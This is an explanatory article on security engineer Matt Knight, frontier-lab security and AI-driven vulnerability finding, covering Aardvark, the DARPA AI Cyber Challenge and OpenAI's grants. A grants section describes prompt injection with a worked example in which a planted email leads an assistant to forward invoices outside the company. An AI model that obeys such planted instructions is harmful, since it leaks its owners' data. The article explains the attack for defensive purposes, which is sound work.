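# Matt Knight on AI for cyber defense and the security of frontier AI labs

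## Matt Knight's career and his work at OpenAI

Matt Knight is a security engineer who built the security program at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He ran the program from 2020, had moved to the company's security products by mid-2025, and announced his departure on January 26, 2026. Old speaker biographies still describe him as OpenAI's head of security or its chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting an organization's systems and data, but he no longer holds either position.

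Knight's views carry weight because he worked at OpenAI, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), while those models went from useless to valuable for security work. He looked back on that period in December 2025 on a podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to the notes for the episode, *The AI That Found A Bug In The World’s Most Audited Code*, the GPT-3 model of 2020 could not make sense of a security log, the running record of what happens on a computer. By the time of the interview, a tool whose development Knight led had found a flaw in OpenSSH, a remote login program whose code researchers had been examining for decades.

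For most of that period, Knight used the technology to defend the company he worked for, so he had a reason to notice when it failed. From 2025 he was also selling it, which is a reason to read his later claims more carefully. He has written little about AI at length. His opinions come mostly from podcasts and conference talks, and OpenAI's publications don't necessarily reflect his views.

### From radio engineering to security

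Knight says he got into security "accidentally". He studied electrical engineering at Dartmouth College, and his first job was writing software for wireless devices. He said on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2024) that he needed a spectrum analyzer, an instrument that shows which radio frequencies are carrying a signal. Spectrum analyzers are expensive, so he built his own from cheap hardware and GNU Radio, a free toolkit for processing radio signals in software instead of circuitry.

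He kept playing with it and found that the same kit could transmit. He could record a signal and play it back, and a lot of devices would accept it as valid. "That really freaked me out," he said. He started doing security research on nights and weekends.

The replay trick illustrates some common security terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Here, the device cannot tell a new command from a recording of an old one. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability, in this case recording the command and sending it again. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, for example by making each command carry a number that the device will accept only once. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have no patch for users to install.

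Fixing a flaw can be harder than finding it. Knight later gave an audience an extreme example. Some low-power radio devices can send messages but can't receive them, so someone has to drive out to the device or climb the telephone pole to update it.

By 2016 Knight was a software engineer and security researcher at Bastille Networks, a wireless security company, where he did the work that made his name among radio engineers. LoRa is a radio standard for small sensors that run for years on AA batteries and reach several miles while sending very little data. Its upper layers were public, but its physical layer, which turns bits into radio waves, was proprietary, so outsiders had no specification from which to build a receiver. *Decoding LoRa* (Knight and Seeber, 2016) describes what Knight found when he reverse-engineered the physical layer.

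A LoRa radio transmits chirps, which are tones that sweep steadily across a band of frequencies, and it encodes data as sudden jumps in the sweep. To read the data, a receiver generates a matching chirp and multiplies it by the received signal. This cancels the sweep and leaves one constant tone for each symbol, and the tone's frequency identifies the symbol. The setting Knight's software first supported has 2⁸ = 256 possible tones, so each one carries eight bits.

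That was the easier half, because the transmitter scrambles the bits before sending them so that they survive interference. Semtech, the chip's maker, had described some of the scrambling in its documents, but the descriptions were wrong. The chip used none of the published "whitening" sequences (fixed patterns of bits that the transmitter combines with the data to make it look random), and it didn't use the shuffling scheme in Semtech's patent either.

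So Knight treated the chip as a black box. He bought a LoRa module that would transmit whatever he told it to, gave it messages he had chosen, and worked backwards from the radio signal it sent. Whitening flips a data bit wherever the pattern has a one and leaves it unchanged wherever the pattern has a zero, so a long string of zeros comes out as the pattern itself.

He published the result as gr-lora, an open-source add-on for GNU Radio. Hackaday's *Building a LoRa PHY with SDR* (2016) said, "Now, LoRa is open to everyone." That was a slight overstatement. The first release handled only one of the six spreading factors, the settings that trade speed for range, and Knight and Seeber conceded that their way of recovering the whitening pattern over the air was "lossy and error-prone". But the black-box approach was the right one, because a competing open-source decoder that followed Semtech's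 documents inherited their mistakes.

Knight presented the work as *Decoding the LoRa PHY* (2016) on December 29, 2016 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large annual hacker conference in Germany. He warned the audience at the start that he had no zero-days to show. He justified the work by arguing that engineers have tools for inspecting Wi-Fi traffic only because somebody once looked below the layer they had access to, and that nobody can comprehensively secure an interface without that kind of access.

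Knight next worked on automating the search for radio vulnerabilities. He was by then a senior security engineer at Cruise Automation, a self-driving car company, and he worked with Ryan Speers on tools for "fuzzing" radios, which means sending them large numbers of odd or malformed inputs to see which ones break them. They presented the software, TumbleRF, and a cheap radio called Orthrus at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2018. River Loop Security, the group they presented for, wrote in *DEF CON 26* that it hoped automated hunting for radio vulnerabilities would push manufacturers toward more secure systems. Knight would later make a similar argument about language models.

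He also co-founded Agitator, a small cybersecurity and radio research company. The Mainstream's *OpenAI promotes Matthew Knight to the position of CISO* describes the company's field as secure systems for dynamic spectrum management, in which radios share frequencies by switching among them as needed.

Knight has described these years loosely. In 2024 he said he had spent "roughly the last decade playing defense", and that most of his career before OpenAI had gone into protecting organizations with comparably valuable research. He did not name them, and as late as 2017 he was still giving talks as a radio researcher at Bastille. His job at Cruise indicates that he did do defensive work before OpenAI, but little of it is public.

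### Roles at OpenAI, and two disputed descriptions

Knight joined OpenAI in 2020, when it was a small research lab preparing to release GPT-3 along with an experimental programming interface that let outside developers send text to the model and get text back. His title was head of security, and the job grew to include privacy and internal IT. In May 2024 OpenAI put him on its new Safety and Security Committee, whose first task was to spend 90 days evaluating the company's safeguards. That August, Black Hat (2024), a security conference in Las Vegas, still listed him as head of security.

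Weeks later, in late September 2024, chief technology officer Mira Murati resigned, and chief executive Sam Altman announced a round of appointments. Business Today's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reacts as longtime CTO Mira Murati steps down* (2024) reported that Knight would "officially become" CISO. Altman added that Knight had already been serving in that role for a long time.

Knight held the title alone for about three weeks. On October 15 Dane Stuckey, who had been CISO of the data analytics company Palantir for more than six years, announced that he was joining OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) described the two men as sharing the role. SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*, relying on Stuckey's post, described him as CISO working alongside Knight as head of security. Knight was probably using both titles.

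By mid-2025 he had changed roles again. Fordham University's *The Year of AI*, the program page for a conference session, describes him as a former CISO and head of security who "now serves as VP of security products", a job it describes as bringing the defenses he built inside OpenAI to the world. Techstrong TV's *Tracking Progress in AI for Cybersecurity* (2025), a listing for one of his talks, still gave his title as CISO on July 8.

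Those dates clarify the claim in the notes to the a16z interview that Knight "spent five years as OpenAI's CISO". He did the work for about five years, but held the title as his main job for less than a year.

Sources also disagree about who was OpenAI's first security hire. Storyboard18 (2026), an Indian business outlet reporting on Knight's departure, calls him the company's "first-ever security hire". Two months later, Fortune published Goldman's *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire* (2026), whose headline refers to Ari Herbert-Voss. He joined OpenAI in 2019, a year before Knight.

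The body of Goldman's article is more precise than its headline, describing Herbert-Voss as the first security *research* hire. He was a doctoral student at Harvard when he saw GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and concluded that it would change the economics of running a hacking campaign. He sent some demonstrations to Altman and to Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy. Both were worried about misuse and asked him to come and study it. His job was therefore to research what language models could do for attackers, while Knight's was to protect the company.

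On that reading, both men can fairly claim to have been first, though in different senses. Even Knight's claim needs a small qualification. Fortune (2026) reported that Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, who joined in 2018, told colleagues on leaving that he had created the "first versions" of several teams, including corporate security. Someone was presumably handling security before 2020, but Knight seems to have been the first person OpenAI hired specifically for that job.

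Knight gave timing as his reason for leaving. He had led the research and product work behind Aardvark, OpenAI's agent for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. (An agent is a language model that takes many steps with tools, such as reading code and running tests, to finish a task.) In his departure note, he wrote that the moment felt right to step away now that Aardvark had launched, and that he expected both the product and the security team to keep growing under new leadership. "Together, we built a security program that now protects a global platform," he told colleagues. Altman replied by thanking him for a world-class security team. Several senior people have left OpenAI over disagreements about its direction, but Storyboard18's account of Knight's note contains no complaint about that direction and no hint of a dispute. Departure notes are polite, though, and this one is the only explanation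 Knight has given publicly.

OpenAI rebranded Aardvark as Codex Security in March 2026. Clint Gibler, who writes the security newsletter tl;dr sec, has since joined OpenAI to lead its cyber work with Mike Aiello, a former CISO of Goldman Sachs. Knight wrote that he looked forward to exploring new ideas. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have announced a new job.

### What a frontier lab has to protect, and from whom

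According to a biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation, Knight's teams are responsible for protecting "the organization, its users, and its technology".

Unlike other companies, AI companies also have to protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing, but the resulting weights are stored in files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without paying for the training and without the lab's safeguards. After a theft, the company can fix the security flaw the thief used, but it can't take back the stolen copy.

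Research secrets are smaller and harder to pin down. They include training methods, designs for future models, and the knowledge of which experiments failed. Much of this fits in a chat message or an employee's memory, and in 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work. Any large internet company has to protect user data, but people tell chatbots things they would not type into a search box. The service itself also has to stay up, and attackers want to use it for their own purposes.

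These do not all need the same treatment. Model weights are safest on a few isolated machines that almost nobody can reach. But researchers need to work with the weights every day, and a service with hundreds of millions of users needs copies on many computers that answer requests from strangers around the clock. A lab's security chief spends a lot of effort on this conflict between security and access, and cannot resolve it by locking everything down.

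The attackers vary too. State-affiliated hackers, who work for a government or with its support, have the patience and money to go after weights and research. Criminals mostly want data or accounts they can sell. Labs also face insider threats, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks information. This is awkward for a lab because the people who produce its secrets are also the best placed to take them.

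Attacks on a lab are different from attacks made with its products. In October 2024 SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 cyber and covert influence operations since the start of that year, including activity by Iranian and Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Disrupting such operations means catching customers who misuse the service, so it is weak evidence about whether the same governments were also trying to break into OpenAI.

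Distillation falls on both sides of that line. Someone sends a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers, which produces a partial copy without access to the weights. Each question can look like ordinary use, so the lab has to spot the pattern across many of them. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post, published on September 30, 2026, about disrupting one coordinated distillation campaign. The method somewhat resembles Knight's work on the LoRa chip, in which he chose the inputs, recorded the outputs and built a substitute.

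## Using AI for defense: Knight's argument and OpenAI's own experience

Knight's argument for using AI in defense starts from a shortage of people. Security teams have more code and logs than they can read. On the OpenSSF podcast in 2024, he asked whether a team has the expertise to find and fix a flaw, and whether it can do so before the flaw causes damage and everywhere the flaw exists. He said every team falls short somewhere and argued that AI "has the potential to help cybersecurity practitioners where they're constrained".

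Logs and code are both text, which a language model can read for as long as someone pays for the computing. One of Knight's examples is the record of commands that employees type on a company's servers. Nearly all of these commands are harmless, and Knight joked in the a16z interview that making a person read them to find the rare exception would be "cruel and unusual". In most companies no engineer is reading them, so a model doesn't have to do this better than a good engineer to be useful.

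Knight does not expect the models to replace security staff. He said there was "no line of sight" to that, because the field already cannot hire enough people.

If AI helps defenders by filling gaps, those with the biggest gaps should gain the most. For Knight, that means open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, whose code the rest of the industry builds on. His example is XZ Utils, a compression library used by major Linux distributions and maintained by one developer. In an attack that came to light in 2024, someone won that developer's trust, became a co-maintainer, and inserted a backdoor just before a release. The backdoor reached pre-release software before an engineer found it while investigating a small unexplained delay. None of the usual security tools had caught it. Knight asked what chance such volunteers have against "the full force of a foreign intelligence service",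 though nobody has publicly established who was behind the attack.

The story shows how thin the defenses are, but it is weaker evidence that AI would have helped. Knight did not claim that his tool would have caught the backdoor, and the co-maintainer who planted it might well have been one of the people receiving the tool's warnings.

### OpenAI's security team tries its own models

When Knight arrived at OpenAI, he hoped to automate much of the security program with GPT-3, but he later said he had managed to automate "nothing." The model could take in only a little text at a time, and its vocabulary suited English prose better than machine records. It failed or made something up when given a few log lines to classify or a piece of buggy code.

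The change came in the summer of 2022, when his team got a half-trained snapshot of GPT-4. They gave it command logs and asked it to act as an expert analyst, summarize what the user was doing, and decide whether a human should review the activity. When the logs showed someone setting up a web server, the model classified the activity as not needing escalation and added tips for making the server safer. The team then gave it more suspicious logs, in which a user accessed stored secrets or opened a connection that would give an outsider control of the machine. The model flagged those for review.

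The team also tried GPT-4 on the leaked chats of a cybercriminal group that had fallen apart earlier that year. The more than 60,000 messages were in Russian, in the shorthand of people in their twenties. The team asked who the group was targeting and what defenders should look out for. GPT-4 identified mostly civilian targets, including transportation companies, and a security appliance the group was using to break in. The team also learned that the victims were mostly finding the intruders and throwing them out, which annoyed the intruders. Knight thought the job would otherwise have taken a team of linguists and technical experts.

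Knight described these demonstrations as "playing with it". The team chose the examples and judged the answers themselves, and Knight gave no error rate. The demonstrations do show that GPT-4 could do something GPT-3 could not do at all.

The tools OpenAI went on to build were much more modest. Pluralsight's *How OpenAI is using their own AI in house for cybersecurity* (2024) reported four of them from a talk Knight gave at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. A model routed employees' questions to the right security engineer. Another tool turned a chat between two engineers into the first draft of an incident report. A chatbot asked employees whether a risky setting on their systems was intentional, so that the engineer who picked up the ticket already had the answer. The fourth tool was a model that checked whether submissions to the bug bounty, which pays outsiders for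 reporting flaws, were in scope. Knight said this model was "not doing any real cybersecurity analysis."

OpenAI also built GPT-4 into AccessManager, the internal service its staff use to request access to sensitive systems. People in a hurry tend to request broad permissions because finding the narrow one takes effort. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) explained that the model suggests more specific roles that would give the person the access they need. Humans check the suggestions because the model can propose the wrong role.

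In most of these jobs, a mistake does little harm. A misrouted message still reaches an engineer, and Knight said using the model to route messages had "only upsides". With the bounty filter, though, a report of a real flaw could go unread if the model marks it as out of scope.

Knight acknowledged several limits. When he asked models for a list of vulnerabilities, they invented ones that did not exist. Recorded network traffic did not split well into the chunks of text that models process. He also named prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the material a model reads and the model follows them. This is a particular problem in security work, where attackers write some of what the defender has to read.

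By August 2026 OpenAI was using models for much more than chores. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that models now triage almost all of its initial security alerts before a human sees them, which is close to what Knight had wanted from GPT-3. A triage mistake could mean dismissing a real break-in, which is more serious than misrouting a message. Brockman gave no figure for how often that happens.

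### Doubling every ten months

In 2025 Knight began to quantify the progress. On April 29 he joined security leaders from Anthropic and Google on an RSA Conference panel, *Shaping the Future of AI Security Through Collaboration* (2025). According to Conference Intel's machine-written summary of the panel (2025), he described an "empirical" curve on which capability doubles every ten months. The listing for his July talk on Techstrong TV gives the same doubling time for "cybersecurity capabilities".

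Twelve months is 1.2 doublings, so capability would grow about 2.3-fold (2^1.2) in a year and 5.3-fold in two. Neither summary specifies the measure of capability or the tests behind it, and Knight does not appear to have published them.

It matters which measure is doubling, because a test score stops at 100% and so can't double for long. A better measure is the time horizon, developed by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) estimated one for hacking. The researchers hosted an AI track at a public contest of security puzzles in March 2025, for which 8,129 human teams had registered. Two AI teams accepted an invitation to compete and entered four agents in total. The best agent finished in the top 10%, or the top 21% of teams that solved anything.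 The agents' time horizon was about one hour of work for a median contestant. At Knight's rate, that would become 2.3 hours a year later. But the contest provides only one data point, which isn't enough to calculate a growth rate, and the results came out after his panel.

OpenAI's own scores rose much faster than Knight's rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models went from 27% on security puzzles in August 2025 to 76% in November. At Knight's rate, they would have reached only about 33% in those three months. The two numbers may measure different things, so this doesn't refute him, but it does make the ten-month figure a poor basis for planning unless someone specifies what it counts.

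### Aardvark follows a code change

Knight saw GPT-4 mainly as a way to save his team time. But he said later models that reason through a problem before answering could do work that had been impossible, and Aardvark was his attempt to use that ability. It began as a research project with Dave Aitel, a well-known application security researcher, about a year before the December 2025 interview.

Suppose a developer adds a page where customers can download their invoices. Aardvark has already read the project's whole repository (its code and change history) and written a threat model, which describes what the software has to protect and how it is designed to do that. Here the threat model would include the rule that customers must not see each other's invoices.

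The developer then submits the new page as a commit, a saved set of changes. Aardvark compares the commit with the rest of the code and the threat model. It finds that the page checks whether the customer has logged in, but not whose invoice they are downloading.

To confirm the suspected flaw, Aardvark runs the software in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm, and tries to fetch one test customer's invoice from another's account. If that works, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes the missing check, and Aardvark scans the patch for new problems. A human then gets the finding and the patch together and decides whether to accept them.

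Unlike the fuzzing Knight used to do on radios, Aardvark reads the code and suggests what might be wrong with it. Developers don't often ask security teams for more findings, but Knight said OpenAI's developers liked the results and did so, partly because the explanations referred to their own code.

In OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the company reported that the agent found 92% of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories. This figure is recall, the share of real flaws that a tool finds:

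recall = real flaws found / all real flaws present

Recall does not measure false alarms. If a repository contains 100 flaws and a tool reports 92 of them plus 8 mistakes, its recall is 92%. If it reports the same 92 plus 9,000 mistakes, its recall is still 92%, but the tool is impractical to use. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, is 92% in the first case and about 1% in the second. OpenAI did not publish Aardvark's precision or the number of flaws in the test.

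The company came closer in March 2026, when it renamed the product Codex Security. It announced that false positives had fallen by more than 50% during the trial, and that findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90%. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the false positive rate could have dropped from 80% to 35% or from 4% to 1.5%.

According to the same announcement, Codex Security had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside customers' code over the previous 30 days. It reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or roughly one critical finding per 1,500 commits and one high-severity finding per 114. A human team could not have read that many commits in a month, so the figures support Knight's point about coverage. However, OpenAI did not say how many of these findings customers confirmed.

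Bugs in well-known software are stronger evidence because outsiders can check them. Knight's best example was the OpenSSH flaw, a memory corruption bug. Such bugs let an attacker make a program overwrite or misread its own memory, and sometimes take the program over. Knight said OpenSSH's developers had fixed the flaw and that it had received a CVE, an identifier in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.

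OpenAI's March announcement names OpenSSH among the projects to which the company reported critical vulnerabilities. Its appendix of examples contains 16 CVE identifiers, for GnuTLS, GOGS and other software, but none for OpenSSH. The OpenSSH bug, which gave the interview its title, may well be real and important, but it is harder to look up than the bugs with listed identifiers.

### Attackers have the models too

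Joel de la Garza, who interviewed Knight for a16z, objected that an attacker with an AI model gets unlimited attempts and needs only one to succeed. "So do we," Knight answered. De la Garza said defenders have to be right every time, but Knight called that debatable, since an intruder who gets in can still be thrown out. The leaked Russian chats are a decent example of this.

The reply is fair, but if both sides have the same tools, defenders need some further advantage to come out ahead. As evidence that they have one, Knight offered his impression that the value of AI was then going "far in their favor", and that most CISOs would agree. He also pointed to OpenAI's reports on state-affiliated hackers, who were experimenting with its models without much success.

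OpenAI later named two such advantages when it described the Defense Factory, its system for continuously finding and fixing its own vulnerabilities. Defenders can give a model direct access to their code, and they can use the newest models before attackers have anything as good. Both advantages help a company with private code, but open-source maintainers, whom Knight most wanted to help, lack the first because anybody can read their code. They have the second only if a lab gives them access.

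The slow pace of fixing flaws is a harder problem for Knight's argument. In March 2026, veteran security executives Kevin Mandia and Alex Stamos told CyberScoop that AI had made flaws quick to find, but that fixing them still took time and effort. Mandia predicted "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two", and Stamos expected at least two to three bad years.

Knight's answer to this is built into Aardvark, which delivers a patch with each finding. That helps with writing the fix, but somebody still has to review it, release it and install it on every affected machine. A company that runs its own service can do this quickly, and OpenAI said its team patched, within hours, the flaws Aardvark found in early internal use. A fix for OpenSSH has to reach machines all over the world, run by people who may not be paying attention, and attackers can see from the published patch where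 the flaw was. Knight knows this problem well, having once had to explain that someone must climb a telephone pole to reach some radios, but he did not address it in the interview.

Conference Intel's summary of the 2025 panel noted the "obvious conflict of interest" in AI companies declaring that AI favors defenders. Some people outside OpenAI agreed with Knight. According to IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* (2025), Heather Adkins of Google and Jeff Moss, who founded the Black Hat conference, both expected AI to help defenders shut attacks down quickly. Adkins added that people would take a while to trust it. Google also sells AI, so Moss's view is more useful as independent support.

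*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think-tank report from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that the net advantage between attackers and defenders is not predetermined, that it varies from tool to tool, and that decisions about research and deployment can shift it. This fits the evidence better than a general claim that AI favors one side.

### The head start in 2026

Epoch AI, an independent research group, tracks how well models can develop exploits against realistic systems. In 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend. Both companies restricted access to those abilities. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a lab's safeguards, were not far behind. Epoch cited an estimate from the UK AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular that one of them, GLM 5.2, was about level with Anthropic models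 released four to seven months earlier.

The index does not show whether attackers or defenders benefit, because defenders use the same skill. Aardvark, for example, shows in its sandbox stage that a flaw can be exploited. Epoch's assessment does establish that the stakes rose sharply after Knight's interview and that defenders are only months ahead.

OpenAI's tone changed accordingly. Knight's panel had agreed in April 2025 that the defenders' window was closing, but in December he was still describing a comfortable lead. In April 2026, OpenAI conceded in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* that malicious actors were using the same capabilities to scale up their attacks. In August, after OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, an OpenAI employee told the Black Hat conference that fully automated attacks "are real now", as Cybersecurity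 Dive reported. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warned of a "limited window" to prepare. These warnings also help to sell security products, but they are less flattering than Knight's message, which OpenAI has good reason to prefer.

There is also good evidence on the defenders' side. Brockman asked one of OpenAI's publicly available models to check his personal website, a simple set of static pages. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, many of them probably harmless on their own, and it spent the next hour fixing them. No security engineer was ever going to audit that site, so this is a small example of the neglected work Knight had in mind.

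The Defense Factory is the larger one and grew out of an emergency effort in which OpenAI mobilized more than 250 people to search hundreds of its own systems. Agents inventory those systems and then scan them for flaws. They try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy, find the team responsible, prepare a patch, and check that the fix works once it is live. People review the most important changes.

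OpenAI published more useful numbers for this than it had for Aardvark. Agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates. Only 19.5% of findings reproduced when the software was run, and after that check the false-positive rate was 0.81%. Some of the findings that didn't reproduce were probably real, since OpenAI had trouble telling a false alarm from a test that had failed to run properly. Still, these percentages show how much work it takes to turn a model's raw findings into reports an engineer can trust. A maintainer who receives the raw findings has to do that work alone, and maintainers had already told OpenAI that their problem was too many poor reports, not a shortage of reports.

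OpenAI also ran into the delay that Mandia and Stamos had warned about, even though it had its own models, a large security staff and full control of its servers. Follow-up checks showed that some patches engineers had accepted into the code had not yet reached all the machines running it.

Brockman still thinks AI may favor defenders in the long run, for a reason Knight did not give in his interview. OpenAI is training models to write code with fewer flaws, and models that are good at mathematics could prove that a program has certain security properties, which has mostly been too laborious for humans. If that works, attackers would have fewer flaws to find, however good their models are. It would protect new software first, and someone would still need to find and fix the flaws in the old code that everyone already depends on, and get the fixes installed.

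## Support for outside defenders and reports on state hackers

Knight most wanted to help open-source maintainers, who work outside OpenAI. While he ran security there, the company supported outside defenders by giving grants to researchers, supplying models and advice to a government contest, and publishing what it had learned about state-affiliated hackers who used its models. Knight publicly promoted the grants and the contest, and later cited the findings about hackers as evidence. But OpenAI's announcements don't name him in connection with any of these efforts, so it is hard to tell how much was his doing.

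### The Cybersecurity Grant Program

OpenAI launched the program in June 2023 with $1 million, to be given out in increments of $10,000 as money, credits for using its models, or an equivalent. The program aimed to get AI capabilities to defenders first, find ways to measure how good models are at security work, and improve discussion of AI and cybersecurity. The suggested projects ranged from patching software automatically to building honeypots, which are decoy systems that lure attackers and record what they do.

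In the announcement, OpenAI responded to the objection that defenders have to be right every time, which de la Garza later raised with Knight. It said that defenders' ability to coordinate is more valuable than attackers' flexibility. Unlike attackers, who keep new tricks secret, defenders can share a new defense with everyone. On that view, it makes sense to fund many small projects and have the grantees share their results, which OpenAI asked them to do.

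OpenAI refused to consider offensive projects "at this time" and didn't explain why. The refusal fits the first aim, since a published attack tool reaches attackers as fast as it reaches anyone else. But offensive and defensive work are hard to separate, because measuring how well a model hacks requires letting it hack something. One project OpenAI funded, at MIT, explored how to automate red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. A tool that did this well would also be useful to an intruder. In practice, OpenAI seems to have judged projects more by their purpose than by their technique.

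Knight called it "our cybersecurity grant program" on the OpenSSF podcast in June 2024 and invited listeners to apply, which suggests that his organization ran it. He did not say who chose the projects. He described the budget as a million dollars in cash plus credits, whereas the launch terms had included the credits in the million. He singled out the idea of using AI to port code to memory-safe languages, which rule out most bugs of the kind Aardvark later found in OpenSSH. He also highlighted confidential computing for GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

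That same month OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reported more than 600 applications and described eight of the funded projects. David Wagner is probably the best-known grantee. His lab at Berkeley was working on defenses against prompt injection, the problem of planted instructions that Knight also named.

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads incoming email and drafts replies. An attacker sends it an email containing an instruction to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. The model receives its owner's instructions and the attacker's email as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. If it treats the attacker's line as an instruction to follow and has access to the invoices, it sends them.

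Database programmers had a similar problem and mostly solved it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no boundary that firm between commands and data. They are trained to follow instructions in ordinary language, and may follow them wherever they appear. Developers can train a model further to prioritize its owner's instructions, and can limit what it is able to do if an attack succeeds. Those limits get harder to apply as companies give agents more tools, because agents need tools to be useful.

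The company Mithril Security used its grant to work on the problem Knight had mentioned of keeping data private while a model runs on someone else's GPUs. A customer who sends a document to an AI provider normally has to trust that the provider's administrators won't look at it. Mithril's prototype used a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that records which software a machine has started and signs the record. The customer can check the signed record before sending anything, and withhold the document if the software is not the version that keeps administrators out. Mithril published its code and a paper on the design, so outsiders can examine the work.

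A third project, at Boston University, aimed to improve language models' ability to detect and fix vulnerabilities in code. Aardvark was applied to the same problem a year or two later. OpenAI's update described the aims of the Boston and Berkeley projects but reported no results for either.

By March 2025 the program had reviewed over 1,000 applications and funded 28, or less than 3%, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). If the original $1 million had all gone to those 28, the average grant would have been about $36,000. OpenAI also set new priorities: patching software, keeping private training data from leaking out of models, detecting advanced attackers, connecting models to existing security tools, and making agents harder to attack. It added "microgrants", credits for trying out an idea quickly.

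None of these updates contains a measured outcome. OpenAI counted applications and grants, but not the flaws that grantees fixed or the organizations that adopted their tools, even though measurement was one of the program's three aims. This doesn't mean the projects failed, since academics usually publish their own results, but the program's record so far shows more interest and activity than effect.

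The program changed soon after Knight left. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* reproduces a notice from February 5, 2026, ten days after his departure announcement, in which OpenAI said it would now focus on deploying its models at large scale and committed $10 million in credits. OpenAI made the change alongside Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders easier access to models with strong hacking skills. Its users still may not steal data, make malware or test systems without permission.

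In April OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first recipients. Socket and Semgrep work on software supply chain security, and Calif and Trail of Bits do expert vulnerability research. OpenAI wanted more teams like these, with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws. The new budget is ten times the old one, but it consists of credits. These cost OpenAI only the computing that recipients use, and they tie the recipients' work to its models. A volunteer maintainer with no record in security research would struggle to qualify, but might benefit from what the recipients find.

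The application form was still online in July 2026 and still excluded offensive projects. Its advice to applicants was that a small, well-executed project tends to achieve more than a big one spread thin, which sounds more like the 2023 program than its replacement.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is a better source of measured results. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this contest from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams had to build systems that find and fix vulnerabilities in real open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours.

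Knight discussed the contest with OpenSSF in June 2024, before the semifinal. He said he was glad to support it and claimed no part in designing it. He thought language models had "historically underperformed" at finding flaws in source code, and he expected success to take a lot more than clever prompts.

OpenAI gave technical support and $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 for each team. Anthropic and Google gave the same, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The teams built the systems and could mix models from all three companies, so the results are not evidence for OpenAI's models in particular.

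Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, set out how the scoring worked. A system could submit four kinds of answer.

| Submission | What the system had to produce | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A fix that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment | A verdict on whether a warning from a code scanner is real | 0.5 to 1 |
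| Bundle | A grouping of the answers that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

An immediate answer earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. A patch was worth three times as many points as a proof, because a maintainer would rather have a fix than another problem. The organizers also tested each patch against the crashing inputs that all the teams had found, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input would fail.

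Wrong answers reduced a team's score on the whole challenge. A system with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of accurate submissions. The penalty is lenient, but unlike Aardvark's recall figure, it accounts for false alarms.

The organizers planted 63 flaws in the final. The seven systems together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA first announced lower percentages because it counted 70 planted flaws, and many news stories still report the lower figures. The corrected announcement mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified. It is a share of all 63, and the systems patched 80% of the 54 they found.

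These totals combine the results of seven systems, so they don't measure what a maintainer would get from installing one. Most important for defense, the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. They patched 11 of the Java flaws but, as CyberScoop reported, none of those in C, the language of OpenSSH and much other old infrastructure.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison makes the systems look too cheap, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the figure as the cost per successful submission of any kind, including an assessment of someone else's warning, while a bounty pays for a real flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This second figure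 is too high, because seven systems were doing the same work in parallel and also found real flaws that had not been planted. The cost of fixing one flaw with one good system probably lies between the two, which would still be cheap next to a security engineer's salary.

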